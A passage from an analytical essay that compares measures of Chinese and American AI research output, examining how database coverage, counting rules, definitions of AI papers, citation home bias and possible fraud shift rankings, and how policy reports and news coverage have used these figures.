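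Hung also gives yearly figures for China. For 2023, the figure is 29.6% in Hung and 29.2% in the corrected AI Index. For 2024, it is 33.1% in Hung and 29.2% in the corrected AI Index. The gap between the AI Index's 17.8% and Hung's 35.9% can therefore be split into steps.

| Step | China's share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2024, all papers | 17.8% | |
| Leave out papers of unknown country | 29.2% | +11.5 |
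| Switch to Hung's figure for 2024 | 33.1% | +3.9 |
| Move to 2025 | 35.9% | +2.8 |

The denominator accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap. The move to 2025 adds less than a sixth, and that figure may change because Hung's 2025 data are provisional. Differences in the AI label, the counting rule and the download date together account for the remaining 3.9 points.

Switching from full to fractional counting would raise the ratio of Chinese to American output by roughly 7%, assuming that every paper with a co-author abroad involves two countries that share the credit equally. In the journal articles that Liu and colleagues studied, 41% of American AI papers had a co-author abroad, compared with 31% of Chinese ones. An average American paper would therefore bring the United States 0.79 of a credit, and an average Chinese paper would bring China 0.85. The AI Index's ratio for 2024 would rise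 from 2.4 to 2.6. Hung's ratio for that year is about 3.0, calculated from the US share of 12.0% in 2025 and its reported growth. The counting rule thus seems to explain less than a third of the difference between the AI Index's ratio and Hung's, and the label and the date of the download explain the rest.

Poleg's two-to-one ratio for 2025 helps check this. Poleg also left out papers with no known country, but used full counting, which should make a small difference. The larger differences come from the choice of papers, since Poleg included only items that OpenAlex classes as articles and whose main topic it places under AI.

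| | AI Index | Hung | Poleg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| What counts as AI | Classifier run on computer science papers in English | Any topic tag under AI or machine learning | Main topic under AI, articles only |
| Counting rule | Full | Fractional | Full |
| Papers of unknown country | Included | Left out | Left out |
| China ÷ US | 2.4 | 3.0 | about 2 |

None of the three puts the United States ahead, but OpenAlex data can't firmly establish whether China publishes twice or three times as much.

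It is also unclear whether China's share grew between 2023 and 2024. The corrected AI Index figures show no growth, while Hung's show a rise of 3.5 points. Both could be right for their own sets of papers, or China may have supplied a larger share of the AI Index's 2024 papers with no known country than of those with a known one. China would need to have supplied 39% of the papers with no known country for the AI Index to match Hung's 33.1%, which is possible, although Dunivin's evidence is against it.

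Hung's earlier figures have a more serious problem. They put China's share of AI publications at 4.9% in 2000, 28.7% in 2010, 17.0% in 2015 and 20.6% in 2020. A statistical test for sudden changes in trend found a break in 2012, which Hung links to the breakthrough in deep learning and China's national AI strategy. A more likely cause is that CNKI's records were disappearing from OpenAlex at about that time. A research boom should have raised China's share, but it fell after 2010, and the national AI plan came only in 2017. The test also found breaks in 2012 for India and the EU, which is consistent with China's recorded output shrinking and everyone else's share rising as a result.

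### What counts as an AI paper

ETO's *New features* explains that the usual ways of finding AI articles all have weaknesses. The traditional disciplines do not include the newest topics, keyword searches fail when researchers change their vocabulary, and experts can read dozens of papers but not millions. ETO's own methods vary by topic. For research on large language models and chip design, CSET's data scientists ran a commercial generative AI model on potentially relevant papers and checked the results against papers that experts had labelled.

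Liu and colleagues show how much search results depend on the search terms by running four searches for AI articles from 2010 to May 2020 in the same Web of Science journal indexes.

| Search | Articles found |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: only the phrase "artificial intelligence" | 13,310 |
| Zhou and colleagues: a list of keywords built from 23 core papers | 57,993 |
| Liu and colleagues | 337,174 |
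| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 532,314 |

The broadest search found 40 times as many articles as the narrowest. The two largest sets also differ. WIPO's search found 72% of the articles in Liu and colleagues' set, but 54% of WIPO's articles are not in that set.

Liu and colleagues built their search by starting with ten core terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural net", and testing another 204 candidates taken from the keywords of core AI papers. They accepted a candidate if the core terms had already found at least 70% of its articles, and rejected it if they had found 30% or less. For each of the 84 terms in between, they read 25 abstracts from the articles that the core terms had missed, and they kept 61 of these terms. They rejected "AI" itself because in the Web of Science it often means artificial insemination or avian influenza.

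Much of the difference from WIPO comes from the terms "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic". Together they matched 195,477 articles, most often in public health and medicine, where logistic regression is an ordinary statistical tool. Only about 4% of the articles were in computer science. A label this broad comes closer to measuring medical statistics than AI, and it could easily favour a country with a large medical research system. This may partly explain why Draux's wide definition, which included bioinformatics, put the United States ahead in total papers.

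Liu and colleagues calculated national shares only for their own search, so their comparison does not show how much the other three would change China's position. Schoeberl and colleagues' test of four methods on CSET's corpus gives a better indication, with ratios of Chinese to American papers ranging from 2.7 to 3.4. The choice of labelling method alone can therefore change China's measured lead by about a quarter, even among methods meant to identify the same field.

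For 2020, Liu and colleagues' data give China just under 45% of the world's AI articles and the United States about 20%. Hung's figures for that year are 20.6% and 18.5%. The American shares are close, but one Chinese share is more than double the other. This could be partly because Liu and colleagues counted only journal articles, used full counting, included Hong Kong and Macau with China, and had data only up to May. The restriction to journals seems the most likely to matter. If so, searching only journals made China look stronger by 2020, whereas Michels and Fu's figures implied that it made China look weaker in 2009.

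### The year in which China overtakes

The choice of field also changes when China passes the United States. Murdick and colleagues compared countries by their share of the most-cited 1% of AI papers from 2010 to 2019.

| Field | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

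These dates are for highly cited work, so they can't be compared directly with dates for all papers. Liu and colleagues, who counted all journal articles, have China passing the United States in 2011. In Hung's series, China catches up in 2005 or 2006, but the CNKI records make that date unreliable.

The choice of database also affects when China appears to take the lead in highly cited work. When Murdick and colleagues repeated the comparison separately in the Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph, the year China took the lead shifted by one to three years, about as much as it differs between subfields. A claim that China took the lead in a particular year can therefore be checked only if it specifies both the field and the database.

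Murdick and colleagues also used an unusual counting rule. A paper with authors in two of the three regions counted for neither, whereas full counting would count it once for each. They found that the rule had little effect, since only 4% of AI papers had authors in two regions.

Murdick and colleagues compare their crossing year of 2018 with the 2025 that Cady and Etzioni projected for the Allen Institute for AI. The two teams' sets of AI papers overlapped by only 29%. The teams also assigned different countries to 10% of the papers, partly because the Allen Institute guessed some countries from institutions' names and websites and from the language of the articles. And they chose the top 1% differently when many papers had the same number of citations. Together, these choices produced the seven-year difference, but Murdick and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed.

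Even within CSET's own collection, three methods of finding AI papers agreed on only 19% of the papers that at least one of them selected. Murdick and colleagues compared a keyword search, an Elsevier method that combines keywords with machine learning, and CSET's own language model. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, agreement rose to 32%. The topic labels that OECD.AI used at the time, which came from Microsoft Academic Graph, selected 2.69 million papers, and CSET's model classified 32% of them as AI.

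CSET's model outscored the other methods by 68% on average in a test. But the test papers came from arXiv, and the correct answers were the subject tags arXiv authors had chosen, which the model had been trained to predict. The result shows that the model reproduces the judgement of arXiv's users well, but it is weaker evidence that the model works equally well on engineering journals or applied research, which account for much of China's output.

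### 60,000 papers or 258,000

Estimates of the world total for 2024 range from about 60,000 papers in Digital Science's analysis, which used Dimensions, to 258,000 in the AI Index, which used OpenAlex. The choice of database can't be the main reason for this gap. The AI Index total is more than four times as high, but OpenAlex is less than twice as large as Dimensions on the figures for late 2025. Draux's totals also come from Dimensions and are far higher than Digital Science's.

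Types of publication explain part of the gap. But the AI Index would still have about 186,000 publications if it counted only journal articles and conference papers, and its conference papers alone would match Digital Science's total.

The way papers are labelled as AI must therefore explain most of the gap. Stanford HAI used the CSO Classifier, a program that compares a paper's title and abstract with a map of 15,000 computer science topics. It looks for exact matches and words with related meanings, removes outliers and adds broader topics. The resulting definition is broad enough that about 41% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex for 2024 count as AI. However, the analysts ran the program only on papers that OpenAlex had already placed in computer science, so a machine learning paper filed under biology does not count. Digital Science's definition would have to be much stricter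 to arrive at 60,000.

Two analyses whose counts of the world's AI papers differ fourfold give very similar results when comparing China with the United States and Europe. In Digital Science's data for 2024, China matched the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. In the AI Index, China's share is 17.8% and the combined share of the United States and Europe is 18.3%, although Europe there includes some countries outside the EU.

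### Breaks between editions of the AI Index

The AI Index has changed both its data and its definition of an AI paper. The 2019 edition used Elsevier's method, according to Murdick and colleagues. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI switched to OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier, and explained that earlier editions had used outside providers with different data and classification methods. Its analysts described the resulting differences as slight. Still, national shares from editions before 2025 are not directly comparable with those from 2025 onward, because the database and the label changed at the same time.

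The 2025 edition stopped at 2023 because it can take until the middle of a year to collect the previous year's papers. The 2026 edition added 2024 using the same database and classifier, but several series jump in that year.

| Measure | 2023, in the 2025 edition | 2024, in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Papers of unknown country | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| Papers at conferences | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Papers from academia | 84.9% | 68.1% |
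| US papers from companies | 16.5% | 24.6% |
| Chinese papers from companies | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Chinese papers from government institutions | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| Papers on machine learning | 75.7% | 37.0% |

The share of papers from Chinese government institutions is very unlikely to have more than tripled in a year. The figures by sector leave out papers with unknown affiliations, so the papers that kept their affiliations in 2024 may have been an unusual sample, with too few from universities. That would be evidence against the assumption that country data are missing at random. Alternatively, OpenAlex or Stanford HAI may have reclassified some institutions. In either case, the apparent rise of company research in both countries is unreliable.

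The fall in the conference share also looks doubtful, and may partly reflect late venue records. In the 2025 edition the share fell by only about two points in the ten years to 2023, and then by more than ten points in a single year. OECD.AI attributes a drop in OpenAlex's data for 2024 to changes in how the database collects and processes records, and expects most of these changes to be one-time shifts. If so, later editions may restore part of the missing data, which would change the 2024 figures again.

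A change of denominator is a simpler explanation for the fall in machine learning's share. The 2025 figure is a share of all AI papers. The 37% in the 2026 edition matches the result of dividing by the total number of topic labels, which is larger because a paper can have several topics. Machine learning thus appears to have lost half its share in a year when the number of papers on it rose by about 7%, from about 183,800 to 195,900.

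## Whether citations give a truer comparison

Comparing countries by citations, or by their number of most-cited papers, makes minor journals matter less. If a database adds 10,000 Chinese papers that nobody reads, China's paper count rises by 10,000 but its citation count hardly changes. Analysts therefore use these measures to judge which country does the more influential research. But the results still depend on which citing papers the database holds, and well over half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China.

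### From citations to rankings

A country's citation share is the number of citations to its papers divided by the number of citations to all papers in the field. A few highly cited papers can dominate this share, so many analysts instead count how many of the most-cited 10% or 1% of papers come from each country. A paper with 10,000 citations then counts the same as one that just qualifies. A top-100 list works the same way, but with a fixed number of papers.

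Poleg, for example, took the same kind of AI articles as in the overall count and kept those that OpenAlex flags as among the most-cited tenth. OpenAlex compares each article only with others of the same type, subfield and year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Poleg's series ends in 2022 to give papers three years to be cited.

A database can count a citation only if it holds the citing paper, has that paper's reference list and can match the reference to the right record. Papers in Chinese often fail to meet one of these conditions. Indexing more Chinese journals would therefore raise China's share of citations as well as its share of papers, as *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (2009) pointed out.

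Counting the Chinese-language papers missing from a database would add citations to American work too. According to *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point* (2018), Chinese papers that cite foreign work concentrate on the leading scientific countries. Suppose a database records 1,000 citations to Chinese AI papers and 800 to American ones, and the missing papers contain another 200 and 50, respectively. Adding them would raise the ratio of Chinese to American citations from 1.25 to 1.41.

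Unmatched preprints cause a different error. If a database treats a preprint and its conference version as two papers, it might give one 70 citations and the other 50. Neither would reach a threshold of 100, although the paper has 120 in total. This hurts whichever country posts more of its work as preprints.

### China's lead is smaller among influential papers

ETO's current figures for English-language AI papers from 2019 to 2024 show how much the choice of measure matters within one dataset. The citation totals below are the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper.

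| | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 459,932 | 261,681 | 1.76 |
| Citations per paper | 22.3 | 33.9 | 0.66 |
| All citations | 10.3 million | 8.9 million | 1.16 |
| Papers in the most-cited tenth | 59,577 | 43,026 | 1.38 |
| Citations to those papers | 6.8 million | 6.6 million | 1.04 |

16% of American papers reach the top tenth, compared with 13% of Chinese papers, and the American papers in that group receive about a third more citations than the Chinese ones. China leads in the top tenth only because it publishes so many more papers.

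Stanford HAI's AI Index found that Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. China led the United States by 1.6 to 1 in citations, compared with 2.4 to 1 in papers. The average American paper had about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one, the same as in ETO's data.

The United States still leads on Stanford HAI's annual list of the 100 most-cited AI papers, which also uses full counting.

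| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| China ÷ US | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The trend is clear, but the American lead in 2024 is too small to mean much. The hundred papers on the list are about one in 2,600 of that year's AI publications. If three purely Chinese papers replaced three purely American ones, China would lead by 44 to 43. Stanford HAI also warns that the list can change as citations accumulate. It lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If six of those had no author in mainland China, China and Hong Kong together would already be ahead.

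Different lists of top papers vary by more than this. RTInsights' *Top 100 Most Cited AI Papers Signal Industry Direction* (2023) reports that the search company Zeta Alpha found American authors on 68 of the top 100 papers for 2022. That is ten more than in the AI Index.

Some of the American decline may reflect companies' growing secrecy. The number of top-100 papers from companies fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. But even if all 11 lost papers were American, they would explain less than two-thirds of the American fall from 64 to 46.

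Limiting the count to leading journals also favours the United States. In Nature Index data reported by Yicai Global, American papers had 42.9% of the citations to AI papers in top journals in 2024 and Chinese papers had 40.2%. In 2020 American papers had more than twice as many citations as Chinese papers.

The comparison also depends on the age of the papers. Across all fields, China had 53.2% of the world's "hot papers", which are heavily cited papers from the past two years, according to China Daily's *China accounts for over half of world's hot papers* (2025). But China was second to the United States in highly cited papers, a category that presumably goes back further, to years when China published less.

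### The same think tank finds different leaders

CSET's analysts found that each country's share of highly cited AI research depends on the cutoff for "highly cited". Cady and Etzioni's forecasts also varied with the cutoff. The Star's *Researchers* (2019) reported that the pair expected China to pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of AI papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% in 2025.

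Even with the same threshold, the top tenth of AI papers, three sets of figures differ on which country led in the late 2010s. CSET found that China passed the United States in 2016. Cady and Etzioni still had the United States ahead in 2018, with 29% to China's 26.5%. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the United States led for 2017 to 2022 as a whole, with authors on 36% of the top papers against China's 31%.

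ETO is part of CSET, but its figures contradict CSET's for nearly the same years. The loss of CNKI could explain this. CSET's corpus included CNKI when its analysts found the 2016 crossover, whereas ETO's post leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and with them many of the citations Chinese authors receive from colleagues in China. The two analyses may also have ranked papers differently, since ETO compared AI papers with others from the same year and CSET has sometimes ranked papers within subject fields.

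ETO's current figures put China back in front, with 33% of the top tenth for 2019 to 2024 and 24% for the United States. Time alone can't easily explain the 12-point American fall, because the two periods share four years. If every year had equal weight, the American share would have to be 36 points lower in 2023–2024 than in 2017–2018. ETO's sources or its way of labelling AI papers probably changed, so I would not read a trend into the difference.

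### Papers with foreign co-authors

International collaboration goes with high citation counts, especially for China, as CSET's figures showed (33%, against 10% for all fields). This doesn't prove that collaboration improves the research. Stronger researchers may find it easier to attract foreign partners, and international co-authors have colleagues in at least two countries who are likely to notice and cite their paper.

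CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI papers came from work without foreign co-authors, so it would be wrong to conclude that China's rise in AI depends on foreigners. Joint papers do make the two countries' totals overlap, however. CSET's earlier study found that US–Chinese collaborations made up 24% of each country's papers in the most-cited 5% in 2019.

### How far China's citations come from home

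Researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more than the volume or quality of that work would predict. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured this home bias using more than 200 million citations to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021. They divided the credit for each article among countries according to its authors' addresses.

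A big country will receive many home citations even if nobody is biased, because it has many researchers who could cite its work. So Qiu and colleagues compared each country's home citations with a simple benchmark. If a country publishes 15% of the world's papers, then 15% of the citations to its work should come from home. Home bias is whatever exceeds this:

home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of world papers

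They then scaled down each country's home citations to the benchmark level and kept all its foreign ones. This works out as

corrected citations = total citations × (1 − home bias)

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that come from home | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Benchmark (implied share of world papers) | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias | 42.3% | 15.9% |
| Total citations, 2000–2021 | 16.9 million | 81 million |
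| Corrected total (calculated from the above) | about 9.8 million | about 68 million |

China's home bias was by far the largest of any major country. Iran and India came next, with 23.2% each. After the correction, China falls from second in the world to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. It falls from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

Differences in subject or language do not seem to explain the result. China had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. The exceptions were space science and pharmacology. Adjusting for distance and language differences between countries made little difference. The researchers also report that in strongly home-biased countries, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic, which supports the suspicion that some home citations are favours or formalities.

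The ranking is weak evidence about AI today because it adds up 22 years of citations. Over that period, China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%, and its share in computer science rose from 2.4% to 42.5%. The study also covers journal articles but leaves out conference papers, which are very important in AI.

More recent figures suggest that China's most-cited papers depend heavily on citations from within China. Science Japan's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) reports the latest survey by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which found that 67% of the citations to China's top-10% papers came from China, up from 41% ten years earlier. The American figure fell from 33% to 23%. For 40% of China's top papers, at least four in five citations came from within the country. The NISTEP researchers Murakami and Igami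 (2025) argue that the rise of China and other countries has changed what the top-10% indicator means.

The pattern in AI is similar. CSET found that China's most-cited AI papers received 65% of their citations from within China. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that, among AI papers generally, Chinese ones got at most half of their citations from abroad, while American ones got more than half.

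### Do all large research communities cite themselves?

Home citations should rise when a country publishes more. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, tested this on about 45 million Web of Science papers. They randomly shuffled the citation links between papers, preserving each paper's number of references and citations received, and the years of the citing and cited papers. They repeated this ten times and compared the real share of home citations with the average in the shuffled networks.

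Deng and colleagues compared five countries and found that all of them had more home citations than chance would produce. But China's ratio of actual to expected home citations was fairly low among the five and had been falling. They conclude that China's home bias is no stronger than that of other large producers and is shrinking, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that it was the strongest in the world and growing.

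Much of the disagreement arises because Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share of home citations from the actual share, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Suppose a country has 5% of the world's papers and gets 30% of its citations from home, and later has 20% of the papers and gets 60% from home. The difference grows from 25 points to 40, while the ratio halves from 6 to 3. Both calculations are correct, and a fast-growing country can easily show a rising difference and a falling ratio at once.

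Division alone would not put China level with the United States, though, since Qiu and colleagues' figures would then give 3.8 for China, 1.7 for the United States and about 7 for India. The rest of the gap may come from timing. Citations arrive years after a paper appears, by which time China's share of world papers has grown. The shuffling accounts for this growth, but a benchmark averaged over the whole period does so less well and probably exaggerates China's bias. Even if the right benchmark for China were 25% instead of 14.9%, however, its home bias would still be 32%, twice the American figure.

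Qiu and colleagues handle differences between fields better, because they repeated their analysis field by field, whereas Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffling ignores those differences. For comparing countries, the difference from the benchmark is also more useful than the ratio, because it gives the part of a country's citation total that exceeds the benchmark. The ratio is better suited to judging how researchers behave.

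The excess may still be deserved. Deng and colleagues point out that when a country leads a field, much of the work worth citing is its own. Foreign researchers may also neglect Chinese work. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, found that American chemists cited Chinese papers 28% less than papers of similar quality from other countries. Cutting home citations without correcting for that neglect would penalise China twice. It is uncertain whether the same neglect occurs in AI. Physics World's *Citations in science are biased towards handful of nations* describes research in which China had gone from under-cited to over-cited by the 2000s, particularly in physics, mathematics, engineering and computing.

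### What a correction would do to the AI figures

None of these studies corrects citations to AI papers for home bias, but a rough estimate is possible. If Qiu and colleagues' figures for all fields applied to AI, China would keep 58% of its citations and the United States 84%. China's lead in the AI Index would then fall from 1.6 times the US figure to 1.1 times.

The correction is smaller when it uses figures more specific to AI. China has about 29% of AI papers with a known country, so a home share of 65% implies a home bias of 36%. The United States has about 12% of the papers. If its home share in AI matches the 37% found across all fields, its home bias is 25%, and China's lead falls only to 1.4. China stays ahead in total citations under either correction, but this assumes that a figure for China's top papers applies to all its papers.

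China's lead in the most-cited tenth of papers is less secure. In ETO's current data, China would lose it if 28% of its top papers dropped below the threshold and no American ones did. If AI resembles the NISTEP figures, 40% of China's top papers get at least four-fifths of their citations from within China. Removing all of these would leave China with about 35,700 top papers, fewer than the United States has. This test is extreme, because many of those papers would stay above the threshold if home citations were only partly discounted, and other Chinese papers would replace some of the rest. It still shows that home bias could plausibly decide which country leads in highly cited AI papers, though not in total output.

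### Retractions and paper mills

Fraud could inflate counts of both papers and citations. Paper mills sell fabricated or worthless papers to people who need publications. China's rewards for publishing would give these businesses customers, but it is unconfirmed how common their papers are in AI journals and how much more common they are in China than elsewhere.

The table shows how much fraud would matter by removing some of China's papers from ETO's totals for 2019 to 2024 and leaving the American total unchanged, which is the least favourable assumption for China.

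| Chinese papers removed | Number | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 4,600 | 1.74 |
| 5% | 23,000 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 46,000 | 1.58 |
| 43% | 198,000 | 1.00 |

So more than two in every five Chinese AI papers would have to be worthless before the United States led in total output.

The number of highly cited papers is easier to manipulate than the total number of citations. If 5,000 papers from paper mills each contained 30 paid-for citations to Chinese work, those 150,000 citations would make up only 1.5% of China's total. But if the sellers directed them to papers that were each 20 citations short of the most-cited tenth, they could lift 7,500 papers into that group, equal to nearly half of China's lead there.

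## What policy claims and forecasts take from the counts

Officials, journalists and forecasters use paper counts to support claims that need very different levels of accuracy. The claim that China publishes more AI papers than the United States only requires the ranking to be right, and a large lead leaves plenty of room for error. A claim about the size of the lead is wrong if the database covers one country's papers more fully than the other's. The date when one country overtakes the other is even more sensitive to error, because when two counts converge slowly, a small change in either can move that date by years. Claims about which country is ahead in AI as a whole need evidence about products, companies and computing power, which databases of papers don't hold. People who repeat a claim often change it from one of these kinds to another.

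### The deep learning count of 2016

The Obama administration set out its priorities for AI research in October 2016 in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. For the plan, analysts searched the Web of Science Core Collection on 30 August 2016 for "deep learning" and for phrases beginning "deep neural net". They concluded that China had overtaken the United States in the number of these publications, and even in the number cited at least once.

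The captions in the plan refer to journal articles, but the notes describe a search for "any publication", so it is unclear which kinds of paper the analysts counted. If they left out conference papers, they missed much of the leading work on deep learning. Including those papers would have helped only partly, because the database's coverage of conference proceedings had gaps. The United States was well ahead at the leading conferences at the time, so the missing papers made China look stronger in the most prominent research. But the lack of Chinese-language journals made China's total output look smaller.

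The rank is believable for journal articles. Liu and colleagues searched the same database's journal indexes for all of AI and found that China had passed the United States in 2011. But the rank is a poor guide to who was doing the leading deep learning research in 2016.

A single citation is also very weak evidence of influence, since it can come from a close colleague. Yet Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research* treated the second count as a sign that China was making more "influential contributions". The article's opening sentence limited the claim to journal articles that mention the two phrases, but its headline covered the whole field. The South China Morning Post stayed closer to the data, reporting that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers published each year on the subject.

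The plan also reports that the number of journal articles mentioning deep learning increased sixfold from 2013 to 2015, or 145% a year. Cady and Etzioni found that the world's AI papers grew from just under 5,000 in 1985 to over 143,000 in 2018, or about 11% a year. The periods are too different for a close comparison, but the use of a fashionable term can grow much faster than the research it describes. For example, a team that wrote about neural networks in 2013 could have called the same work deep learning two years later.

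Little in the plan depended on these counts. NITRD's main argument for public funding was that companies spend too little on long-term research and on areas without a clear profit. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether the United States still ranked first.

### The Australian technology tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) uses paper counts to warn governments about dependence on China. It sells access to its Critical Technology Tracker and lists government departments among its users. For each technology, ASPI collects five years of papers from the Web of Science, including conference papers, and keeps the most-cited 10% from each year. According to its *Methodology*, ASPI uses fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its authors, and then splits each author's share among the institutions they list.

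The number of technologies in which China leads has risen in every edition, starting with the 37 that ASPI (2023) reported.

| Edition | Papers from | Technologies led by China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 37 of 44 | 84% |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 57 of 64 | 89% |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 69 of 74 | 93% |

Most of the increase from 57 to 66 in the number of technologies China leads came from ASPI adding technologies to its list. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) explains that ASPI had added ten, and that China led eight of them. Among the original 64, China's net gain was one. The list stayed the same for the next update, when China gained the lead in three more technologies, including natural language processing, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026).

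China's lead in machine learning is much larger than its lead in language processing. From 2019 to 2023, it had 36.5% of the highly cited machine learning papers, 2.4 times the United States' 15.4%. In the 2026 update, ASPI raised the "technology monopoly risk" for machine learning to high, a rating that requires the leading country to have at least eight of the top ten institutions and three times the highly cited output of its nearest competitor. China must therefore now have at least three times the highly cited output of the United States.

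However, CSET found the United States ahead in machine learning for 2018 to 2022, using its own corpus and methods. The likely causes of the difference are how each team found its papers, which other papers it ranked them against, and the preprints and conference papers that only CSET had. The counting rule explains very little of it, because fractional counting raises China's ratio to the United States by only a few per cent. CNKI doesn't explain it either, because CSET's corpus included it at the time, which should have helped China if anything.

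The search for papers may well matter most, but outsiders can't check it because ASPI keeps its search terms secret to prevent manipulation of later editions. ASPI found about 954,000 machine learning papers from 2003 to 2023, whereas Liu and colleagues found 337,000 articles for the whole of AI from 2010 to May 2020. ASPI covered more years and included conferences, but the difference is large enough to suggest that its definition takes in a great deal of applied work, where China tends to do best.

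Marina Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, argued that ASPI's citation measure gives large organisations an advantage because it includes self-citations, which ASPI treats as legitimate. A related problem is China's home bias in citations, though its lead in machine learning is big enough to withstand a severe test of this. Across all fields, 40% of China's top papers get at least four-fifths of their citations from within China. If 40% of China's highly cited machine learning papers were excluded, and no American ones, the ratio of Chinese to American papers for 2019 to 2023 would fall from 2.4 to 1.4.

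In language processing, the United States had 24.8% of the highly cited papers from 2019 to 2023 and China had 24.1%, so a small change in the data could have put China first. China has since taken the lead, but its margin may be just as small. The Web of Science may also leave out papers from the ACL conference, which would probably favour China.

Some of the technologies have too few papers for a confident ranking. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* rates AI hardware's monopoly risk as high for 2021 to 2025. For the 2024 edition, ASPI found only 4,082 papers on AI algorithms and hardware over 21 years, 434 of them highly cited. China's 30.9% share for 2019 to 2023 was therefore at most 134 highly cited papers, and the US share of 14.0% was at most 61. A few dozen papers from conferences that the database doesn't cover could change the rating.

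The rating also depends on what ASPI counts as one institution. In 2024 it split the University of California into its campuses, but it still treats the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with its many institutes, as a single entry. This helps the academy rank first in 30 technologies. The effect on the monopoly rating is harder to predict, since splitting the academy could put several of its institutes in a top ten or leave none of them there.

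ASPI acknowledges that the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength. The 2026 article nevertheless concludes that, for the 41 technologies with a high rating, the question is now "how to avoid future technology dependency". A high rating is evidence that research papers are concentrated in one country, but products need not be. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, e-mc2.gr's copy of a *Nature* news story, quotes an expert who makes this point about aircraft engines. China ranks first in research on them and, according to ASPI, had about 75% of the high-impact output in 2025, but publishing many influential papers doesn't necessarily bring engineering skill or commercial success.

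A government worried about recruiting scientists would find a different leader in ASPI's tracker than one worried about research output. Across all the technologies, the United States employs the largest share of the people behind the most-cited 1% and 10% of papers. ASPI could trace careers only for researchers with an ORCID, a free personal identifier, and enough detail in their profiles, so the figures understate China's share if Chinese researchers use ORCID less than Americans do.

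### An old share in the coverage of a new report

Stanford HAI published its 2026 AI Index in April. A few days later, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that China had produced 23.2% of the world's AI publications and received 20.6% of the citations. The citation share comes from the new edition, but the publication share matches the figure in the previous edition, which covered 2023. That same publication share appears in Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), next to a citation share of 22.6%. The summary doesn't mention that a fifth of the papers had no recorded country.

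Mixing the two years changes the apparent quality of Chinese papers. If China had 23.2% of the papers and 20.6% of the citations, its average paper would have 11% fewer citations than the world average. With the new edition's 17.8% of papers, it would have 16% more. Neither comparison is reliable, because the total includes papers with no recorded country, which probably pull down the world average, as they did in 2023.

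China's share of papers with a known country was 29.2% in both years, so a journalist who replaced the outdated 23.2% with the current 17.8% would have made the error larger.

Chinese state news agency Xinhua made a safer claim in *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), ranking China first in the world in the number of AI publications and citations without giving shares. China is first in both even though missing country data lowers its recorded share, and its citation lead over the United States remains after a rough correction for home bias. Xinhua also reported that the United States still produces more top-tier models and higher-impact patents.

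Digital Science's counts led to larger claims. In *China outpacing rest of the world in AI research*, Hook told Research Information that governments were using AI as a strategic asset, akin to energy or military capability, and that China was "actively leveraging this advantage". Paper counts can show that China has a large research base, but not how its government uses it.

Times Higher Education reported a more modest finding from the same analysis, that China is the strongest AI research collaborator of the United States, the UK and the EU but needs them less than they need it. Better database coverage of Chinese domestic journals would probably strengthen the evidence that China needs its partners less. Papers that Chinese researchers publish in those journals seldom have foreign co-authors, so adding them would lower the share of China's research that involves partners abroad.

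### Forecasts of when China would overtake

In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni forecast that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2020 and in the most-cited 1% in 2025. They worked for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and used over two million AI papers from Microsoft Academic Graph.

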